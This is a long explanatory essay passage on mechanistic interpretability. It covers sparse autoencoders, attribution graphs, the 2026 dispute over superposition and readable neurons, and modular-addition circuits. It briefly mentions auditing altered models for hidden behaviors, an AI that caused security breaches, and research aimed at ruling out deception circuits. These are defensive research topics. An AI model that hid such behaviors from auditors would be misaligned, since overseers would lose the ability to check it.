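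Suppose a layer has just two neurons, with activations 3 and 4. The autoencoder could describe this with two features, one for each neuron, with activations of 3 and 4. It could also use a single feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of 5, because 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4. Both descriptions are perfectly accurate. But if λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first and only 0.5 for the second. If the neurons often have activations in this proportion, training will tend to create a feature for the combination. (All the directions here have length 1. Without some such rule, training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.)

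The 2023 study broke 512 neurons down into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human evaluator who did not know which were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder, as this study did, has already assumed that only a few features are active at a time and that each corresponds to a direction in the activations.

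An autoencoder describes what is present at one point in a model, but not how the model got from there to the next point. A transcoder helps with this. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it takes in what goes into an MLP layer and learns to predict what comes out, so researchers can put it in the layer's place. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. They trained it to minimize:

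Σ ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖w‖ · a)

The first sum runs over the layers. In each layer, y is the output of the original neurons and ŷ is the transcoder's version. The second sum runs over every feature in every layer. For each feature, a is its activation, w is the list of all the weights through which it contributes to outputs, and ‖w‖ is the length of w. The formula includes ‖w‖ so that shrinking a and enlarging w doesn't lower the penalty. As before, λ sets the strength of the penalty. The function tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1, and the constant c determines how quickly. A very active feature therefore adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty is roughly a count of the active features.

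### From features to a graph

The features come without names, so researchers label a feature by looking at passages of text in which it is active, the tokens it makes more or less likely, and the other features it connects to. Features in the early layers often respond to a particular word, and those in the last layers often make the model more likely to output a particular word. The features in between tend to be more abstract and harder to label. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from software-generated labels but generally found human labels more reliable.

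They then trace how the features produced one output from one prompt. A model with transcoder features in place of its neurons does not behave exactly like the original. To correct this for the prompt they are studying, they add error terms that supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, and they copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine which tokens information moves between. The adjusted copy has exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so it is behaviorally faithful by construction. It may still not be explanatorily faithful, because it could reach that output by a different route.

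The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of an arrow from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. If a feature has an activation of 3 and the weight is 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to the next feature. A negative weight makes the next feature less active. The strengths of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input, so the graph shows exactly what made the feature active in the adjusted copy.

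Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and arrows that matter least to the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about a fifth of the behavior the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain. The researchers then group features with similar roles and draw a simplified diagram of the groups. They do the grouping by hand because no automatic method they tried worked well enough.

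The diagram is a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by turning a group of features in that model down or up and checking whether other features and the output change as the diagram predicts.

Such tests can show that an explanation is too simple. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59, one set of features works out the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, and the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 for the last digit. Suppressing the features for the final 9 should then have given 92, as if the model had added 6 and 6, but it answered 91.

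### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. In the paper's introductory example, the model correctly completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably work this out in two steps, first recalling that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. But the model might have memorized the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

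The attribution graph contained both steps. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated a group that the researchers labeled "say a capital" because it promotes the names of capitals as output. The Texas and "say a capital" groups together activated a "say Austin" group, which made "Austin" the most likely next word. Some Dallas features also promoted "Austin" directly.

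Lindsey and colleagues finalized their labels and groups before testing the graph. They first inhibited one group at a time by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their normal values. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas and "say Austin" features became less active, but the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the "capital" features, the "say a capital" and "say Austin" features became less active and the Texas features stayed about the same. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features made the model continue with something other than a capital.

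The researchers next tested the effect of changing the intermediate step. They ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching graph that led through California to Sacramento. When they then inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

This is strong evidence for the two-step explanation. Neither California nor Sacramento appears in the Dallas prompt, and a memorized link between Dallas and Austin would not explain why the model produced Sacramento. The same procedure worked with some places that are not US states, but for some of them the researchers had to activate the new features more strongly, perhaps because those features fit the circuit less naturally.

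The tests tell us less about the shortcut. Feature activations are never negative in normal use, so inhibiting features this strongly puts the model in an unusual state. The experiment shows that the route through Texas can determine the answer, but not how much the answer normally depends on that route and how much on the shortcut. Some of the agreement between the graph and the tests is also automatic, because the procedure holds the earlier layers fixed at values that the graph already implies, so Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

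### What the example leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. The published examples are successes, and even in these the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The diagrams simplify the findings further. One feature in the Texas group responds to text about law and government in Texas, which has little to do with this prompt. Another feature makes "Austin" *less* likely just when it is about to appear, and the researchers suspect that this feature regulates the model's confidence.

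Two omissions keep the Dallas explanation from fully meeting the four requirements. The error terms stand for computation that nobody has interpreted. And because the researchers copy the attention patterns, the graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why it moved. The explanation is model-level, its predictions could have failed, and the swap is good evidence that the model really uses something like a representation of Texas. But the explanation has gaps between cause and effect, so it is closer to a well-tested outline of a mechanism than to a complete account of one.

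Even so, it supplies grounds, one of the four kinds of knowledge that responsibility can require. Someone who has seen the graph and the swap knows that the model answered "Austin" at least partly because it had represented the state as Texas. The arrows also show which features counted for or against the result and how strongly, much like the reason explanations that Baum and colleagues wanted for Herbert.

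The graph does little to help people predict what the model will do. It covers one prompt, and the researchers had to make another graph to learn how the model handled Oakland. It suggests that the model will treat other cities in the same way, but anyone could find that out more easily by asking the model about them. It also suggests a limit, which is that the model might name the wrong capital if it places a city in the wrong state, but it doesn't show for which cities this happens. An understanding of moral significance has to come from other sources, as it would with any account of a mechanism.

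## Whether the parts of a network can be read: the dispute over superposition

The explanation of how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from "Dallas" to "Austin" replaces neurons with features that a second network learned, and adds error terms for whatever that second network failed to reproduce. Researchers accepted this substitution because they believed that nobody could understand neurons, the units a network actually consists of, by looking at them one at a time. In late 2026 several researchers argued that this belief was largely mistaken. Their dispute with the skeptics bears on the second premise of the argument, that researchers can identify the parts of a trained network and read what they do.

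### Two ideas that are easy to confuse

A neuron is *polysemantic* if it responds strongly to several things that seem unrelated. The best-known example is a neuron in an image classifier that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Someone who sees that such a neuron is active can't tell which of these things the model has detected.

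*Superposition* is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. As the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, superposition is only one possible explanation for the polysemanticity that researchers observe.

A small example shows how sharing can work. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative, and needs to represent three features. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

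A = (1, 0)  B = (−0.5, 0.87)  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later part of the network measures how strongly a feature is present by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the results. It sets negative totals to zero. If only A is present, with a strength of 1, the activations are 1 and 0. The reading for A is 1, and the readings for B and C are −0.5, which become zero. Two neurons can therefore represent three features without error, provided that only one feature is present at a time.

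If A and B are both present with a strength of 1, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and both features get a reading of 0.5, half of what it should be. If B is only half as strong as A, its reading is zero. If all three features are present at full strength, they cancel out, and the activations are the same as if none were present. Researchers call this interference.

The harm depends on how often the features occur together. If each appears independently in 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs that contain any of them contain more than one. If each appears in half of all inputs, that share rises to 57%. Superposition therefore does a network more good than harm when features are rare, but not when they are common.

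Both neurons in the example are polysemantic, since the first responds to all three features and the second to B and C. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, so a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove that the network represents more features than it has neurons. Suppose the layer has two neurons and represents only two features, with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere. Yet both neurons respond to both features, because the directions don't line up with the neurons.

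### Why researchers turned to learned features

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote that it would be "very convenient" if each neuron corresponded to one clear feature, such as the color red or a left-facing curve. They trained very small networks and found that these used superposition. The features formed regular shapes, such as the triangle in the example above, pentagons, tetrahedrons and digons, which are pairs of features that point in opposite directions. The networks could also carry out at least some computations on features stored in this way. But the researchers thought it was very unclear which of these findings would carry over to real networks.

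If they did carry over, reading neurons one by one would be hopeless. A network could pack in its features in many almost equally good ways, so the mix of features a neuron responded to would be nearly arbitrary. Researchers would first have to separate the features, which is why they began training sparse autoencoders.

### The argument that networks are already clean

Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability startup Goodfire, helped produce the early evidence for superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued, as a working hypothesis, that researchers had misread this evidence. The essay starts with a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019 in the image classifier InceptionV1, where a car feature seemed to spread into a group of neurons for dogs. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature among the dog neurons for later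 neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron retrieves it, and knows of no second published circuit of this kind.

The cat and car neuron has a new explanation too. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article on the essay, Cammarata thinks it detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. The weakness of this kind of explanation is that an ingenious person can find something in common between almost any two things. The explanation is more convincing if it also predicts something new, for example that the neuron will respond to a plain V.

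Cammarata's experiments with retrained networks avoid this problem. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable. Cammarata trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with later changes to the architecture that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. In this version, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had made the original layer hard to interpret, the new layer should have been hard to interpret too, because the number of neurons had not changed.

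Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in the smaller ones covered broader categories, rather than mixing more unrelated things together as superposition suggests they should. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a large one had separate neurons for particular kinds. This is good evidence about image classifiers, although it depends on somebody's judgment of which neurons are interpretable. Language models have to store far more facts, so the pressure to share neurons could be greater.

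For language models, Cammarata counts *poles* rather than neurons. A neuron's two poles are the positive and negative sides of its activation, which can do different things. In most current language models, a neuron computes its activation by multiplying two numbers. One is a gate, which is close to zero when closed, and the other can be positive or negative. If the gate is 2 and the other number is −1.5, the activation is −3. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers, its output vector, and adds the result to the model's running calculation. A negative activation therefore pushes the calculation in the opposite direction from a positive one.

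From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles do one main job, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% do two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters. Earlier work found neurons much harder to interpret. In 2023, a rater who studied a small Anthropic model could form no hypothesis about the median neuron, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started judged about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

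Neurons look less mixed when features are counted per pole rather than per neuron. In the example with three features, the second neuron is positive for B and negative for C, so each pole represents one feature even though the neuron represents two. Elhage and colleagues would call a pair of opposite features a digon and count it as superposition. A network in which every pole represented exactly one feature could therefore still represent twice as many features as it has neurons. But this form of superposition does little to make the network harder to read, because the sign of the activation shows which feature is present.

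Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to *recursive generalization*. During training, a neuron that responds to one thing begins to respond to something closely related, and then to something related to that. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". By the end of training, such a neuron responds to things with no obvious connection, although each step made sense.

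This would mean that the mixtures are not arbitrary, which would help researchers understand them, but they might still be unpredictable. Someone who knew only that the neuron detected "iy" couldn't tell that it would extend to "diy" rather than to some other word with those letters, and would still have to look for each offshoot.

The 90% figure also depends on whether weak responses count. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, so it has several related jobs if they count and one if they don't. Cammarata accepts this and warns against treating the figure as precise. The software that judged the neuron also wrongly counted some of its jobs as unrelated. It had looked only at the preceding text, while the neuron was often detecting that "boat" was about to come next.

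### Pruning, describing and simulating neurons

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, including Cammarata, followed with a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They asked whether neurons could fail as units of explanation in any of three ways. A neuron might have no identifiable role of its own, it might respond to too many different things for a short description to cover, or the description might be too vague to predict what the neuron does.

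The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, an MLP layer consists of many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The researchers ran the model on text and set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence comes from its most extreme activations, the top and bottom 3%.

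The researchers pruned each run separately, so a neuron that was dispensable for one passage could be essential for another. The result therefore doesn't show that the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons. Loss is also averaged over a great deal of text, so a behavior that appears once in a hundred thousand passages could vanish without noticeably changing the average. People who have to answer for a model may care most about such rare behavior.

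Tigges and colleagues next traced which earlier parts of the model activated a neuron and which later parts used its output. They grouped the results into *modes*, the distinct functions that a neuron performs. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. The exceptions include a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, and the researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

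AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each one. Given only a neuron's description and a passage, a judge model predicted whether the neuron would fire. It was right 95% of the time when it had to distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text. This is a fairly easy test, because a passage about Colorado, for example, looks very different from random text. It would be harder to distinguish that passage from one about Utah.

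Even 95% accuracy can be too low when the event is rare. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on one passage in a thousand, and the judge mislabels 5% of the passages where it fires strongly and 5% of those where it doesn't. Out of a thousand passages, the judge would flag about 51, and only about one of those flags would be correct.

The researchers also used the descriptions to simulate neurons. Switching a neuron off makes the model's predictions worse. Replacing its strong activations with the ones that the judge predicted token by token repaired 73% of the damage that the procedure could have repaired. This test is more demanding because a description has to capture how strongly the neuron fires as well as when, and the model has to be able to use the predicted activations. In another test, a model used the descriptions to write new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything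 in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that only summarized the known examples would be unlikely to make this possible.

### Neurons in circuits

Other researchers had already found that neurons could serve as the parts of circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The model had to choose the right verb after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars", where "have" is correct and "has" is not. The researchers estimated how much each neuron affected the choice, kept the neurons with the largest effects and held all the others at their average activations. They scored the resulting circuit like this:

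faithfulness = (d_circuit − d_none) / (d_model − d_none)

Here d is the amount by which the correct verb's score exceeds the wrong verb's. Arora and colleagues measured it for the circuit, the whole model and a model with every neuron held at its average. If these values are 3.8, 4 and 0, the faithfulness is 0.95. A good circuit has a faithfulness near 1, and the model without that circuit should have a faithfulness near 0. Arora and colleagues came close to both values with a circuit of about 200 neurons. The test measures only the choice of verb, so it shows what the previous section called behavioral faithfulness.

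They also explain why earlier researchers had thought that circuits built from neurons had to be much larger than circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. Those researchers had usually measured the output of a whole MLP layer, which mixes the contributions of many neurons. Measuring the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap.

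Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas example with neurons in a version of the same model. They found small groups of neurons that carried out particular steps, such as going from a city to its state, and they could change the model's answer by altering those groups. Neurons have an advantage over learned features because they are part of the model. The model certainly computes with them, and studying them doesn't require error terms to correct for an inexact copy of the model.

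### Reading what a neuron adds

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what each neuron contributes to the model's output, whereas most attempts to interpret a neuron start from the text that activates it. Their work addresses three common objections to studying neurons.

One objection is that neurons respond to unrelated inputs. For example, a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for a question about password-cracking software and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes "John" more likely, because the answers are John the Ripper and John. An automated description of the inputs that activated the neuron did not mention the name. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

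Another objection is that a representation's meaning seems to change from one layer to the next. If so, researchers would need a new dictionary for every layer. But Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

The last objection is that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirm this, since they usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This suggests how a model could store more facts than it has neurons without using the same neuron for unrelated concepts. It could use one neuron for "John" in many facts and combine it with different neurons each time.

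Knowing how a neuron affects a network's output doesn't always provide the knowledge that responsibility requires. Suppose Herbert's hiring system has a neuron that always makes "reject" more likely. It fires when an applicant lacks a required qualification, and also when an applicant's college is historically Black. The neuron's effect is clear, but to know the grounds for rejecting April, Herbert also needs to know what made it fire. An explanation of a decision therefore has to include both what activates the neuron and how it affects the output.

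### More neurons in larger models

Tigges and colleagues took their pruning figures from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%.

Larger models needed a smaller *share* of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the *number* it needed for each token was about 20 times higher. The number rose in all four families of dense models, which are models without separate experts:

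| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The study also qualifies the result for Goodfire's own model. That model has a shared expert that processes every token, in addition to the experts that the router chooses, and Tigges and colleagues had left the shared expert untouched. With it included, they had kept about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12% for the same loss, so the model is still sparse, but less so than the 7.8% figure suggests.

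The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends an expert only similar tokens, the neurons inside will respond to a narrow range of tokens, whatever they compute. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens by a standard statistical method instead of using the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It had not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

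None of this refutes Cammarata's estimate that 90% of poles have one main job. Counting the neurons a model uses at once doesn't test whether each of them makes sense, and inneratom-ai plans a separate study of the labels. The counts do show that a model can have a very large number of clean parts. Anyone who has to answer for the model also faces the question of how many of those parts a person could read.

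### Other doubts

Several researchers quickly said that people were making too much of Cammarata's essay. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary of the MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch that made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question.

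Potts had a point in October, when the evidence on language models consisted of preliminary audits. The November studies provided firmer evidence for the claim about neurons but didn't resolve his other complaint. Hilton's and Cammarata's figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. A researcher could label 90% of the poles in a model correctly and still explain only a tiny part of how the model writes a computer program.

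The choice of test material also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people want interpretability partly to anticipate what models will do in unfamiliar situations. A description that works on ordinary text may fail on nonsense, on new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, or on prompts designed to get around the model's safety training. The post suggests judging an explanation by whether it tells people more about the model's behavior than they could learn by reading the prompt. It also notes that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether these results hold for models with secret architectures. The studies by Tigges, Arora and inneratom-ai used open models, and the neuron that adds "John" also comes from one, so their evidence about the most capable models is only indirect.

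*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* adds evidence from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, against explaining networks by their neurons. Explanations based on AlexNet's neurons were less complete and harder to interpret than ones based on principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. This fits Cammarata's view that early architectures were messy for reasons specific to them, but it also shows that not every trained network has clean neurons.

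Superposition might also occur in one part of a transformer and not in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, the list of numbers for each token to which every layer adds its results, because the residual stream has a greater need for compression and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. This is plausible because a model has far more neurons than the residual stream has numbers, so the neurons' output vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another. Unless many neurons write the same thing, what they write must overlap. A researcher could then understand two neurons well and still have trouble working out how much one affects the other.

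### Who has a stake in the answer

Goodfire, where Cammarata, Tigges and their coauthors did this work, has a strong commercial interest in it, because a company that sells explanations of AI models is worth more if people believe such explanations are achievable. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how their AI had caused security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

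The researchers who support Goodfire's view have some connection to the company. Anthropic, where Shone and Dunlap work, is one of Goodfire's backers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, lists Goodfire among the outside groups that would assess OpenAI's models from within. The list also includes Transluce, where Arora and several coauthors work. On the other side of the dispute, Nanda works for a competitor of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

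These interests are a reason to check the results, which is possible because the models are open. inneratom-ai's check led to a moderate correction. Cammarata's estimate that 90% of poles have one main job needs a similar check more urgently, because it depends on many judgments about what counts as one job. The essay does reject evidence that Cammarata had helped to produce, which counts somewhat in his favor.

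### From readable parts to a readable whole

The second premise doesn't depend on which side of this dispute is right. If Cammarata is right, the readable parts are neurons. If superposition is common, researchers can still use learned features, as they did to change the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento. In both cases they can identify some parts of a trained network and read what those parts do, and experiments that interfere with those parts give evidence that the readings are correct.

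Readable neurons would still make the work easier. Researchers wouldn't have to train a second network for every model, or wonder whether they were explaining that network instead of the model itself. They could also follow the same neurons throughout training. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons already help an auditor find hidden behaviors in altered models.

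It is much less clear that readable parts would make the whole network readable, partly because all these studies concern MLP neurons. A complete list of neuron descriptions would leave out how the attention layers work, just as the graph for Dallas did.

The unexplained neurons could also matter more than their share suggests. Cammarata couldn't explain 2 to 4% of poles in Qwen3-32B. If the same share of the neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs were unexplained, that would be about 5,700 to 11,400 neurons on every token. A researcher can't assume that these neurons are unimportant without knowing what they do, and rare or complicated behavior may be the hardest to label.

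Even an accurate label for every neuron might not reveal what the neurons do together. Suppose Herbert's system has one neuron for gaps in a career and another for women's names. A hiring system might detect both without treating anyone unfairly, but it discriminates if it lowers women's scores for gaps and not men's. If a single later neuron responds to the combination and lowers the score, a researcher could find and describe it. But the same effect could come from thousands of neurons that each lower the score very slightly and have accurate labels unrelated to discrimination. A researcher would have to add up their effects to discover the pattern, and would first need a reason to look for it.

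## Complete understanding as a research goal

Some researchers hope to understand models completely, mainly because the unexplained part of a model could contain its most dangerous mechanism. None of the standards of responsibility described earlier requires complete understanding, and the third premise of the argument requires only that an account built from a network's parts be complete *enough*. If researchers could produce a complete account of a frontier model, the premise would be true.

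### Three senses of completeness

"Complete understanding" of a model can mean at least three things. A model is fully *labeled* if researchers have an accurate description of every part. Its behavior is *derivable* if they can work out what the model does from those descriptions and the connections among the parts. They have a *guarantee* if they can show that the model contains no dangerous mechanism.

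Labeling every part of a model does not by itself make the model's behavior derivable, since the labels may not explain what the parts do together. Anyone with the weights can work out a model's output by doing all the arithmetic, which is the same as running the model, so a derivation shows understanding only if it takes much less work than that.

One example is enough to prove that a model has a dangerous mechanism, but a guarantee that it has none has to cover the whole model. That doesn't require labeling every part. If Herbert's company could prove that an applicant's college has no effect on the ranking, it would rule out one way of discriminating against April without describing anything else in the system. But a proof needs an exact definition, and "dangerous mechanism" is much vaguer than "effect of the college".

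### Adding numbers modulo 113

The best-known attempt to explain a whole network used a very small one. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50, the sum is 150 and the answer is 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions, and it eventually answered almost all the others correctly, so it had not just memorized the answers.

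They found that the network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a 113-hour clock. Neighboring numbers are 3.19 degrees apart, which puts 100 at 318.6 degrees and 50 at 159.3 degrees. The two angles add up to 477.9 degrees. Subtracting a full turn leaves 117.9 degrees, which is the position of 37.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines the angles x and y of the two numbers with formulas from school trigonometry:

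cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

It then scores every possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. The correct answer, 37, has an angle of zero and gets the highest possible score, 1. But on this circle the wrong answer 38 would get 0.998, which is too close to 1. The network therefore uses five circles, on which neighboring numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as far apart, and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, 37 gets a total of 5 and 38 gets about −2.

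Nanda and colleagues supported this account with several kinds of evidence. The weights that connect neurons to answers contained almost nothing except patterns for the five circles. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula based on one circle explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation. When the researchers replaced those neurons' activations with the formulas' values, the network's loss rose by only 3% and its accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five patterns from the outputs made the network perform much worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss by 70%. These tests check the account against the network's intermediate steps as well as its answers, so they are good evidence of explanatory faithfulness.

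Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could also look for it in earlier versions of the network. It developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, while the network was still failing on new questions. Performance on those questions jumped only afterward, as the network lost what it had memorized. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still describe this setting as the most complete demonstration of tracking a mechanism during training. But Nanda and colleagues had learned what to look for by studying the finished network, and they had no general way to predict when such a jump would happen.

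### What later work corrected

*Progress measures for grokking* claims to "fully reverse engineer the algorithm". *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) replicated the result for addition modulo 113, but other work showed that the account was less general and less complete than it had seemed.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. Some used the "clock" algorithm above. Others, whose attention layers could not adjust how much information came from each number, used an algorithm the researchers called "pizza". The pizza networks also place the numbers on a circle, but they take the point halfway between the two numbers instead of adding the angles. All pairs with the same answer have halfway points on the same line through the center, so the network can find the answer from which line the point is near. When the network was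 reduced to one circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its output scores, and the clock formula about 75%.

The pizza algorithm has trouble when two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, because the halfway point is then at the center, where all the lines cross. The network gets around this by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite each other on one are not opposite on another. With one circle it answered 32.8% of questions correctly, and with three it answered 91.4%. Someone who tested only the finished networks would see two systems that add correctly and could easily assume they worked the same way.

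Whether these are two algorithms or one depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks carry out the same abstract procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem from number theory. That could be true even though the networks combine their inputs differently.

The other gap was inside the network. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, pointed out that Nanda and colleagues had described what went into the MLP layer and what came out, but not how the layer turned one into the other. Yip and colleagues supplied an explanation for the pizza networks. Each neuron there has its own offset, an angle φ, and the offsets are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons' contributions is therefore like estimating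 the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one for each neuron. The exact area is given by an identity:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, w converts numbers to angles on one of the circles, and the integral runs over a full turn. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The left side describes what the neurons do, and the right side is the score the network needs, apart from the factor of ⅔.

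Yip and colleagues also proposed measuring such an explanation by how much work it saves someone who wants to check the layer's behavior on every input. By this standard, trying all the inputs shows no understanding. They used their explanation to prove limits on the layer's error without trying every input, and the work required grows only in proportion to the number of weights. The limits could be loose, since Yip and colleagues counted one as informative if it showed that the error was smaller than the quantity the layer was estimating. Still, this is derivation in the demanding sense, and a small step toward a guarantee.

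After several years of work by different teams, researchers can label nearly every part of such a network and derive most of its behavior. Nobody needed this understanding to trust the network, because a computer can test it on all 12,769 possible inputs. A frontier model accepts far too many inputs to test them all. Understanding one circuit in one layer also took Nanda and colleagues a great deal of manual work, and they wrote that larger models would require automated methods.

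### Four programs for large models

The most ambitious proposal comes from Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who helped to start the field. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Olah, Elhage and colleagues hoped that researchers would one day be able to list all of a model's features and use the list to guarantee claims about every feature, such as that none takes part in deceiving users. They recognized that looking for a "deception" feature would not work, because a harmless model also has to represent deception to summarize *Othello*. Researchers would have to show that no feature representing deception takes part in the circuits that determine what the model itself does.

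Sparse autoencoders were supposed to produce a complete list of a model's parts, but they reproduce its activations only approximately, and what they leave out could include a dangerous feature. If neurons turn out to be readable, as the 2026 studies suggest, researchers already have a complete list of the parts of every MLP layer. Cammarata calls the retrained image classifier "the first non-trivial neural network I feel I mostly understand". That is encouraging, but mostly understanding an image classifier falls far short of proving something about every circuit in a language model.

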